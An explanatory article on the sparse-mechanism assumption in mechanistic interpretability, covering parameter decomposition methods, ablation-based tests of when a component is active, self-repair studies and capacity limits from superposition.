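# The sparse-mechanism assumption: why a network should use only a few of its mechanisms on any given input

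## The assumption and the terms it needs

The sparse-mechanism assumption is a premise in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. It holds that a network learns many mechanisms but uses only a small share of them on any single input. A mechanism is a part of the learned algorithm that does one job. A language model presumably uses quite different mechanisms to predict the weather and to translate Ancient Greek. And if one of its mechanisms links "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", that mechanism is irrelevant to nearly all the text the model processes, such as a cake recipe or a rental contract.

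Researchers rely on the assumption to find mechanisms in a trained network's weights (or parameters), a very long list of numbers that can be split into parts in endlessly many ways. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for a split whose parts match the mechanisms. Following the assumption, they favor splits in which most parts can be removed on most inputs without changing the output. Most of this work is in three papers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) and tested it on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version (SPD) that takes less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to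 a small language model with 67 million parameters.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact "The sky is blue" using exactly one mechanism. The mechanism may involve many neurons scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space (one number for every weight in the network) implements it. Varying the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but setting the weights' component along it to zero should make no difference on any other input.

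These examples favour the assumption, because facts about basketball players and the colour of the sky are narrow, and it is easy to believe that a model rarely uses them. Whatever mechanisms a language model uses to track word order or sentence boundaries are presumably active on almost any text, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention some parts of their model that are nearly always active. The assumption is therefore best read as a claim about most mechanisms on most inputs.

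### Weights, rank-one matrices and ablation

A network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by one or more weight matrices and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The intermediate vectors are the network's activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text and consist of several "heads" that run in parallel. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each position separately, and their individual units are usually called neurons. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four attention layers and four MLPs,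 with 24 weight matrices in total, not counting the ones that convert words to vectors and back.

The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one matrix. It is the product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, and applied to an input $x$ it gives $u\,(v \cdot x)$. The number $v \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and the result is the vector $u$ scaled by that number. In the usual shorthand, the matrix reads one direction, $v$, and writes another, $u$. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces. A small case:

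$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand piece of the sum responds only to the direction $(1,1)$, and the right-hand piece only to $(1,-1)$. Suppose the data contain only multiples of these two vectors. On the input $(1,1)$, the whole matrix gives $(2,2)$. The left-hand piece alone also gives $(2,2)$, and the right-hand piece gives zero because its direction is at right angles to the input. On $(1,-1)$ the roles swap. So each input needs only one piece, and the other can be removed for that input without changing the output.

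Ablating a piece means multiplying it by zero, which removes it from the sum. A partial ablation multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. If ablating a piece preserves the output, the piece was not needed on that input. The next section gives the precise conditions for calling a piece "active". VPD works with rank-one pieces of this kind, called subcomponents, and a full component may combine several of them across several matrices.

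The same matrix also splits by columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This division is just as correct. Each piece now uses one coordinate of the input, as in a neuron-by-neuron account of a layer. But both inputs have two non-zero coordinates, so both pieces are needed every time. Whether a network uses only a few of its parts therefore depends on how we divide it.

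Neurons have the same problem as candidates for mechanisms. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they object that it is needlessly long and that its units are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron takes part in several unrelated jobs. One job can also be spread over many neurons. They cite work from as early as 1981 on representations that span several neurons, and more recent work on representations that span several attention heads or even several layers. In the VPD decomposition, subcomponents of the attention layers typically spanned more than one head. Counting active neurons or heads is therefore not the same as counting active mechanisms, though the first count may be evidence about the second.

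One reason jobs and neurons don't correspond one to one is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, some property of the input that the activations represent. In the standard example, a toy network has to pass five features through a layer with only two dimensions. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so training spaces them out like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other. Measuring along one feature's direction when only its neighbour is present gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero. A later nonlinearity can remove this interference if it stays small. Superposition matters for decomposition because a matrix may hold more mechanisms than it has rows or columns, so Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than rows or columns.

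### Where the assumption comes from

The general idea is older than parameter decomposition. Mixture-of-experts networks, which Braun and colleagues trace to 1991, contain separate sub-networks called experts and a gate that selects which of them handle a given input. Designers build sparsity into these networks. The sparse-mechanism assumption is the stronger claim that ordinary networks end up organised in a similar way, without a gate or separate experts.

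The APD paper introduces the assumption as a step toward its method. Braun and colleagues write that for any given input a network "should not require all of its mechanisms simultaneously", and cite three earlier works in support, though none of these is about mechanisms in the paper's sense.

The oldest is Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied residual networks for image recognition, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the signal can also bypass the block. After training a network of 54 such blocks, they deleted one block at a time. No single deletion noticeably affected accuracy, except for a few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting a single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance. They argue that $n$ blocks with bypasses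 amount to $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block leaves half of these paths intact, whereas deleting a VGG layer breaks the network's only path.

This result is striking, but it is not evidence for the sparse-mechanism assumption. Veit and colleagues removed the same block for every image and measured the average error. They found that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, and they compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Every model in an ensemble contributes to every prediction, but removing one does little harm because the others compensate for it. Error also rose smoothly as more blocks were removed, which fits this comparison, and was around 0.2 with ten blocks missing. A network in which every block contributes a little to every image could produce all of these results.

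The other two citations are to Zhang and colleagues' *MoEfication* (2022) and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas's *Attention is not all you need* (2023). *MoEfication* is more relevant because it argues that a transformer's feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts, though its units are still groups of neurons. The main result of *Attention is not all you need* is that networks built purely from attention lose rank extremely fast as they get deeper. This result is about depth, so it would take further argument to show how many mechanisms one sentence needs.

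In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite the same three works for a more modest claim, that networks appear not to use all of their *parameters* on every input. This can happen when the weights read directions at right angles to the current activations, as in the two-by-two example above, or when they feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero. The VPD paper "take[s] for granted" the claim about mechanisms, but gives a different kind of reason for it. If a network used all of its mechanisms on every input, it would not be modular, with distinct parts doing different things on different inputs, and nobody could decompose it into separable functional units.

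This is a fair reason to try the method, but it gives little support for the assumption itself. A network might not be modular, and then the right conclusion would be that decomposition is hopeless. The paper seems to acknowledge this in a footnote, which says that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

### Not all, or only a few

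The assumption has a weak form, that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and a strong form, that it uses only a few on any input. The two are easily confused. If a network has 1,000 mechanisms and a typical input needs 950 of them, the weak form is true and the strong form is false. Explaining the network's output on that input would still require studying 950 mechanisms.

The modularity argument supports only the weak form, because distinct parts can do different things on different inputs as long as the inputs differ somewhat in the parts they use. The strong form requires separate evidence. It makes the assumption useful, both for telling a good split from a bad one and for keeping explanations short. Apollo Research, where Braun and colleagues developed APD, stated the strong form with some caution in the forum post announcing the method, saying that only a small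 subset of the components "might be used" on any given data point.

Bushnaq and colleagues also allow for a weaker version than either of these. They say that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, and add in brackets that "at least" it doesn't use them all by the same amount. This allows for a network in which every mechanism contributes something to every output, some a great deal and most very little. One can still rank the mechanisms by how much they matter, but the number "in use" depends on the threshold one chooses.

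How demanding the strong form is also depends on the size of a mechanism. If a whole network counts as one mechanism, it is in use on every input. If "knowledge of basketball" counts as one, it is in use whenever the subject comes up, but if it is divided into a separate lookup for each player, each lookup is used far more rarely. The APD paper prefers "mechanism" to the more common word "circuit" because "circuit" suggests many moving parts, and a piece of a network's algorithm can be as small as one logic gate or one lookup. It is much easier to believe that most mechanisms are unused on most inputs when they are that small. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, so the size is partly left for the method to determine.

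### Claims that sound similar

Several other ideas about neural networks are also called sparsity. The most familiar is that most of the weights are zero, or could be set to zero without harm. This is a property of the whole network, regardless of the input, and it neither implies the sparse-mechanism assumption nor follows from it. The two-by-two matrix above has no zeros, yet each of its two inputs uses only one of its two pieces. Conversely, a matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal has zeros for half its entries, but if the inputs vary freely in both coordinates, it needs both nonzero entries for almost every input.

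A more closely related claim is that features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the properties a network can represent are present in any given input. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, rely on this claim when they describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Braun and colleagues distinguish mechanisms from features by saying that parameter components are better thought of as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as representations of properties of the input. In their example, a layer applies the same $d$-dimensional linear map to every activation vector. A dictionary method can keep finding finer and rarer features in these activations as its dictionary grows. But the layer has only one mechanism, the map, so APD ought to return a single $d$-dimensional component, however rare the features are. Mechanisms may also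 operate on features that are not sparse.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that even when features are sparse, it takes an extra assumption to conclude that activations are a sum of those features. His counterexample is a language model with a thousand features for different animals, each rarely present and each with its own direction, all inside a fifty-dimensional part of the activations. In some toy networks, feature sparsity and mechanism sparsity coincide. When APD decomposed the toy model of superposition, each component it found corresponded to one input feature, so results from that network cannot show which kind of sparsity the method depends on.

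The "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is the closest of these terms to the sparse-mechanism assumption in wording, but the furthest from it in meaning. It comes from causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causal variables behind raw data such as images. A mechanism there is a process in the world, such as the way lighting and an object's position produce the shading in a photograph. The hypothesis is that when the distribution of the data changes, for example from street scenes by day to street scenes by night, only a few of these processes change. It is therefore about how many processes differ between two sets of data, whereas the sparse-mechanism assumption is about how many of a network's own mechanisms are used on a single input.

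## What it means for a mechanism to be active on an input

Counting the mechanisms a network uses on an input requires a test for whether it uses a given mechanism. The parameter decomposition papers test this by removing components, which can be done one at a time, all together, or in arbitrary mixtures. These three tests agree in simple cases but give different results when components interact.

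### Three tests by removal

Let $\theta^*$ stand for the network's weights, split into $C$ components so that $\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$, and let $f(x|\theta)$ be the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The simplest test removes a single component. Component $c$ is inactive on $x$ if

$$f(x\,|\,\theta^* - P_c) \approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*).$$

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Bushnaq and colleagues measure the difference between two outputs by their KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The largest divergence that still counts as "$\approx$" is a matter of choice.

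Single removal treats each component separately, so it gives no licence to remove two. Ten components might each pass the test while the output collapses without all ten. For the claim that a network used *only* certain components, we need to know that those components are enough by themselves. Braun and colleagues therefore start from joint removal. They give every component a switch $s_c(x)$, set to 1 or 0, and run the network with only the switched-on components:

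$$\kappa(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\,P_c, \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x) \ll C, \qquad f(x\,|\,\kappa(x)) \approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*).$$

The second condition builds the strong form of the sparse-mechanism assumption into the definition. If the network needs most of its components on $x$, no setting of the switches satisfies all three conditions. The definition also makes activity a property of a set of components, since whether one component can be removed may depend on which others are removed with it.

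Braun and colleagues then tighten the definition. If the inactive components play no meaningful part in producing the output, it should be possible to remove any of them, wholly or partly, while leaving the others in place. They express this with "ablation curves", paths from the intact network to the one with only active components left. Inactive components may shrink at different rates along a path but may not grow back, and the output has to stay the same along every path. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and the VPD paper state the same idea with masks, numbers that multiply the components:

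$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*) \quad \text{for all } r_c \in [0,1].$$

A separate network learns to predict $g_c(x)$, the causal importance of component $c$ on input $x$. If $g_c(x) = 1$, the component's mask is fixed at 1, which leaves the component unchanged. If $g_c(x) = 0$, the mask may take any value from 0 to 1.

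VPD masks rank-one subcomponents separately at each position in the text, but the masking must preserve the model's outputs at all positions. A subcomponent can therefore be active at one word because the model uses the subcomponent's output there to predict a much later word.

Joint removal tests only the case where all inactive components are completely removed, whereas the any-combination test covers removing any of them, fully or partially. Ten inactive components already give 1,024 choices of which to remove completely, and partial removals add a continuous range of cases between them. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of these combinations.

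Partial removals need to be checked as well as full ones because networks are nonlinear. Suppose a component feeds two ReLU neurons and the output is $\text{ReLU}(m) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(m - \tfrac12)$, where $m$ is the share of the component that remains. The output is 0 whether the component is intact or completely removed, but $\tfrac12$ when half of it remains, because the two neurons' effects cancel at full strength but not at half strength. A test that only removed the component completely would miss its effect on the neurons.

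Bushnaq and colleagues argue for testing every combination of inactive components mainly so that explanations of single inputs can be combined to cover many inputs. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. We want a network built from both sets to behave correctly on both inputs. On $x_1$, that network still contains the components that only $x_2$ needs, so only some of the inactive components are missing. A test that removes all the inactive components at once does not cover this case, but the any-combination test does. The any-combination test also rules out certain components that someone could invent to fit individual inputs.

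### Two reasons a rank-one piece can be removable

Scaling a rank-one piece $uv^\top$ by a mask $m$ changes the layer's output by $(m-1)(v \cdot \varphi)\,u$, where $\varphi$ is the vector of incoming activations. If $\varphi$ has no component along $v$, then $v \cdot \varphi = 0$ and the change is zero for every $m$. This holds regardless of the rest of the layer, though removing pieces of earlier layers might change $\varphi$ and make $v \cdot \varphi$ nonzero.

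The piece can also be removable when $v \cdot \varphi$ is large, because later steps discard what it wrote. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $+1$ from piece A and $-4$ from piece B. Its total input is $-3$, so it outputs zero. Without A, the input is $-4$ and the output is still zero. Removing A makes no difference only because B keeps the input negative. Without B, the input would be $+1$ and the neuron would fire.

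For this reason Bushnaq and colleagues keep two meanings of "active" apart. Causal importance depends on the final output. What they call the subcomponent activation is the strength of the local response,

$$a_c = \lVert u_c \rVert\,(v_c \cdot \varphi),$$

where the length of $u_c$ puts subcomponents on a common scale. In the example above, A has a clear subcomponent activation and could have a causal importance of zero. They call causal importance in many ways a perfect definition of "active", but it is not a local one: to know its value, one has to know what all the later layers do.

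Superposition routinely makes components respond to inputs without affecting the output. In the pentagon example, a subcomponent that reads one feature's direction also responds to the neighbouring feature, even if the next neuron then filters the response out. Braun and colleagues point out that theories of computation in superposition predict this pattern throughout a network. Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly expect only some interactions to be causally important. Counting the components that respond locally would therefore tend to overstate how many the output depends on, perhaps by a lot.

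### Components that cancel, suppress or back up one another

Three small cases show how the tests differ. Let $a$ and $b$ be the masks on components A and B, where 1 means the component is intact and 0 means it has been removed.

| Relation | Output | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Active by single removal | Active by joint removal | Active by any-combination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
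| Cancelling | $a - b$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | both | neither | both |
| Suppression | $\text{ReLU}(a - 4b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | neither | B |
| Backup | $\min(1,\, a + b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither | one, A or B | one, A or B |

Joint removal detects the backup pair, which single removal misses, but it misses the cancelling pair, which single removal detects. It is therefore not simply a stricter version of single removal. The any-combination test includes both tests, because removing one component and removing all of them are among the combinations it covers.

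Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the cancelling pair and count both components as important. Both can matter even though they add up to zero, because they may cancel on this input only. Suppose another input needs A and not B. Joint removal keeps neither component for the first input and only A for the second. A network made from the components it keeps therefore contains A without B, and gives the wrong output on the first input.

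Whether a component counts as active also depends on how the network is divided into components. If A and B form a single component, one mask $m$ scales both, so the output is $m - m = 0$ for every $m$ and the merged component is inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related concern about their method, VPD, which masks subcomponents separately and groups them into components afterwards. It therefore tests more combinations than the finished components require, and they say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

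Less intuitively, B is active in the suppression case even though the neuron it acts on stays off. This seems right, since preventing an output is also an effect, but an explanation of what a network does on an input may then have to include components that prevent other things from happening.

Backup, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, is harder for any test of this kind. The test shows that one of them has to stay, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Graded causal importances allow even more solutions, since any pair of values with $g_A + g_B \geq 1$ passes, including one half each. Training will arrive at some answer, but that answer need not reflect any difference between A and B in the network, where both were present and contributed in the same way. A mechanism can therefore be removable on an input even though the network used it, and a decomposition with few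 active components would describe something sufficient for the output without describing everything the network did.

### Evidence from self-repair

How much this matters depends on how common backups are in real networks. Researchers have found that when they remove part of a language model, later parts make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, examined a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. They compared two effects on the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when later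 layers can respond to the removal. For most prompts and layers, removal lowered the score by less than the loss of the direct effect alone would predict. At middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score.

Two changes produced this recovery. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe both with a toy equation, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ is the part they remove and $f$ is a later response. In self-repair, $f$ is a backup that is zero while $x$ is intact and takes $x$'s value when $x$ is removed. In erasure, $f = -x$ always, so removing $x$ also removes the response. Under the any-combination test, as in the suppression case above, the eraser is active but the signal it erases is not.

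Some researchers had suspected that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that disables random units. But the Chinchilla model learned backups even though it was trained without dropout. A layer is a very coarse unit of analysis, however, and surely holds many mechanisms.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later parts of the network restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than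 the original contribution on others.

They also attribute a share of it, possibly 30%, to LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size whether or not a head has been removed. Removing a head usually shrinks the activations, so LayerNorm then amplifies what is left, including other support for the same token. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. This amplification occurred on about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Ablating a parameter component also sets its contribution to zero, so LayerNorm probably affects removal tests in parameter decomposition in the same way.

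Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these experiments found backups. They argue that the parts that seem to step in were already at work in the intact model, counteracting the part that the experimenter removes. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' true-or-false signal from full strength through zero to its reverse, and recorded the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions.

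Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution changed nearly linearly with the strength of the signal. A true backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal gets weak and then rise. In 68 of the 81 cases the contribution depended reliably on signal strength, and in 52 of these it rose as the signal fell. The researchers call these 52 directions counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

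If this account holds generally, much of what looks like backup is closer to cancelling or suppression, and the any-combination test has a definite answer in those cases. But the evidence is still limited to a single preprint, which covers one main task and a smaller check on GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

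*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in one model. As the researchers removed ten "retrieval" heads from Pythia-410M one after another, the response of backup heads grew. Copy suppression, in which heads lower the score of a token the model is about to predict, faded almost to nothing. When the researchers cut only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the backup response did not appear. Its trigger therefore seems to take a less direct route, and a simple opposition between two directly connected parts would not explain it.

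The clearest example of two mechanisms where either can be removed, but not both, comes from a very small model partway through training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed attention heads that help Pythia-14M tell the senses of ambiguous words apart. At training step 2,000, removing two heads in the third layer together did far more damage to that layer's representations than removing either one. By the last checkpoints, removing one particular head did nearly as much damage as removing both. Calling only one of the heads active would have been arbitrary at step 2,000, but by the end that head was fairly clearly the active one.

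Redundancy can also involve many more than two parts. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) picked out five induction heads in each of several models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Removing all five cut the measured gain from this ability by between 3.6% and 63.7%, and the two smallest reductions were in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. Someone who removed heads one at a time, or even five at a time, could easily conclude that GPT-2-large doesn't use its best induction heads.

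All these studies removed layers, heads or neurons, so they show that redundancy is common among the parts an architecture provides, but not how much would remain among well-chosen components. For example, two heads that compensate for each other's removal may both contain pieces of one mechanism, and a parameter decomposition could in principle put those pieces into a single component.

### How small an effect counts as none

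So far the examples have used effects that are either large or exactly zero. Most real components presumably have some small effect on most outputs, and then the answer depends on the tolerance. Take a component whose removal would change the output by $e$, in proportion to how much of it one removes, and let $\tau$ be the largest change one accepts. Removing a share $1 - g$ changes the output by $(1-g)\,e$, so the lowest causal importance that keeps the change within the tolerance is

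$$g = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{e}\right).$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, an effect of 0.005 gives an importance of 0, an effect of 0.02 gives 0.5, and an effect of 1 gives 0.99. Causal importance is a poor measure of effect size, since the third component has fifty times the effect of the second but only about twice the importance. This fits the definition in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, where a component is unimportant to the extent that one can ablate it without affecting the output.

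Small effects can also add up. Consider a thousand components that each shift the output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards, so their effects cancel. Removing a random half of them typically changes the output by about 0.016, but removing the five hundred that push downwards changes it by 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, nearly every random combination passes, while the worst one changes the output by ten times the tolerance. If the any-combination test covers every combination, a large share of these components would have to count as active, although each has almost no effect.

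Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that in many theoretical models of superposition, circuits not in use on a given input still add a little interference, and someone free to choose the worst removals could keep all the noise of one sign and delete the rest. They want to count such circuits as unimportant, so they deliberately weaken the test. When VPD searches for harmful removals, it has to use the same ones on a whole batch of inputs, which makes it hard to exploit noise peculiar to one input. To judge how much robustness is enough, they suggest considering which removals a person would realistically make when studying or editing the model, but they admit that they have no fully satisfying answer.

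They also concede, in a footnote, that the supposedly inactive circuits "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output. They think leaving such circuits out is usually worthwhile, because the description becomes far shorter and stays mostly faithful. This seems reasonable, but it changes what "inactive" means. A component can now count as inactive on an input even if the network used it there, as long as ignoring it will rarely mislead anyone.

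Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the largely binary importances with a cut-off scale for each subcomponent, so that one could choose how much accuracy to give up and see which subcomponents to keep. The number of subcomponents active on an input would then be a curve that rises as the accuracy loss allowed shrinks. Any single count, including those reported for language models, is one point on such a curve.

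## Theoretical reasons to expect few active mechanisms

The three arguments for expecting a network to use few of its mechanisms on each input are based on modularity, the variety of skills a language model learns, and the limited room in each layer. Only the third is quantitative, and it has received most of the theoretical work.

### Modularity

A network can have separate parts with separate jobs even if every part is active on every input. For example, a network with two inputs and two outputs could have one half that computes the square of the first input and another that computes the sine of the second. Both halves are active on practically every input, but they are clearly separate because no weight connects them. Simple cases like this are counterexamples to the modularity argument in the VPD paper, according to which a network that used all of its mechanisms on every input could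 not be split into separable units.

Idle parts matter more for Bushnaq and colleagues' method for finding the split. Removal tests identify a part by comparing inputs where it can be removed with inputs where it is needed. In the two-halves network, each half is needed on almost every input, so the tests give no reason to prefer two components to one.

### A long tail of skills

The quanta hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues is about what models learn. It holds that a language model's ability consists of many discrete skills, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A few skills help with a great many predictions, and most help with very few. More exactly, the share of predictions that benefit from the $k$-th most useful skill is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ for some positive $\alpha$. A model that has learned the $n$ most useful skills still makes errors for want of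 the others, in proportion to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If larger models learn more skills, their error falls smoothly with size, even though they learn each skill all at once. The hypothesis is attractive mainly because language models do improve smoothly as they grow.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ten-thousandth most common skill is useful a million times less often than the most common one, so nearly all skills would be unused on nearly all predictions. If each skill has its own mechanism, nearly all mechanisms would be unused too, consistent with the sparse-mechanism assumption.

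The smooth curve is weak evidence for this conclusion, however, because its shape depends only on the rare skills a model has not yet learned. Suppose that 300 more skills were useful on every prediction. Any model of reasonable size would have learned them first, so they would barely change the curve for larger models. The hypothesis can therefore explain smooth improvement whether a typical prediction uses one skill or hundreds.

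The step from skills to mechanisms is also uncertain. Completing a rhyming couplet may be one skill, but it presumably draws on mechanisms for sound, grammar and meaning that other skills use too, so a prediction that needs only one skill could still need dozens of mechanisms.

### How much active features disturb one another

A layer has limited capacity because its number of dimensions and neurons is fixed. If a model can perform more computations than that, some of them have to share dimensions or neurons, and they interfere with one another when they run at the same time. When too many run together, the interference overwhelms their results. So a model that has many computations and still predicts well must run only a few of them at once.

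We can work out the size of the disturbance for features that a layer merely stores. Let the layer have $d$ dimensions, and let each feature $i$ have its own random direction $\phi_i$ of length 1. If $k$ features are present, each with strength 1, the activation vector is the sum of their directions. Now measure along the direction of an absent feature $j$:

$$\phi_j \cdot h = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} \phi_j \cdot \phi_i.$$

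The answer should be zero, but two random directions in $d$ dimensions are not quite at right angles. Their dot product has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The sum of $k$ independent products has variance $k/d$, so the typical noise is $\sqrt{k/d}$.

The smallest GPT-2 model has activation vectors with 768 dimensions. At that width, 20 active features produce noise of 0.16, and 400 produce 0.72, compared with a signal of 1. Suppose the layer stores 10,000 features and a later step treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present. With 20 features active, about 10 absent features would cross the threshold by chance. With 400 active, about 2,300 absent features would cross it, and nearly a quarter of the active ones would fall below it.

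These figures are for the typical case, where positive and negative products partly cancel. In an unlucky combination, the products all have the same sign and the noise can reach about $k/\sqrt{d}$, which equals the signal at only 28 active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report a matching general result in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features.

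According to Shi and colleagues, a more complex readout, which searches for a sparse set of features to explain the activations, can work with a width proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A neuron can't run such a search, because it only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. The nonlinear function helps, but its benefit also depends on sparsity. When two features share one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

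The calculation also assumes that all the directions are random, but a network could reserve dimensions for the features it uses most often. Suppose that 300 features are always active and that their directions are orthogonal to each other and to those of all other features. This leaves 468 of the 768 dimensions for the rarer features. If 20 of those are active, the noise on a readout there is $\sqrt{20/468}$, or about 0.21. If all 320 active features had random directions in the full space, the noise would be about 0.65. Interference therefore limits how many features can be active among those that share dimensions, but a model could still keep a few hundred others constantly active.

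### How many computations fit

Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with the logical AND, which gives 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Recognising "Michael Jordan" takes something like an AND, since there are many other Michaels and Jordans. The network must compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features, on inputs where at most $s$ of the features are present. For each pair, some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within a small error of the correct answer.

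The obvious solution gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random selection of features and set its threshold so that it fires when at least two of them are present. One can then read off the AND of features A and B by averaging the neurons connected to both.

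This average is inaccurate when A is present, B is absent, and some third feature C is present. Any neuron connected to all three then fires because of A and C, and contributes to the wrong answer. Few of the neurons connected to A and B are also connected to C, so the error stays small as long as few features like C are present. With $d$ neurons, the error bound is of order $s^2 \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$, where $s$ is the number of features present and $m$ is the number the layer can handle. The bound grows with the square of $s$, but only slowly with $m$.

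In a deep network, errors from one layer would grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that clean up the noise. Their main theorem is about logical circuits with $m$ gates per layer, of which at most $s$ give a 1 on any input. A network can imitate such a circuit with a width of

$$d = \tilde{O}\big(m^{2/3} s^2\big),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. It gets all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs right.

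Solving for the number of gates gives $m \approx d^{3/2}/s^3$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a layer of 10,000 neurons has room for a million gates if only one is on at a time, about 16,000 if four are on, and 8,000 if five are on. Since 8,000 is fewer than the number of neurons, it would then be better to give each gate its own neuron. The theorem therefore shows a benefit from superposition only when a handful of gates are on in each layer. However, it gives a width that is sufficient, not one that is necessary, so other constructions may work with more gates on.

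A mechanism in a language model may well be more complicated than a logic gate. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, therefore asked how large a network must be to do the work of $T$ small networks with $n$ parameters each. Their answer was about $kTn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if at most $k$ of the small networks receive a nonzero input at the same time. A network of a given size can therefore hold only half as many small networks if twice as many of them run at once. The post now carries a notice that some of its mathematics was wrong, because the noise in this construction grows too much from layer to layer.

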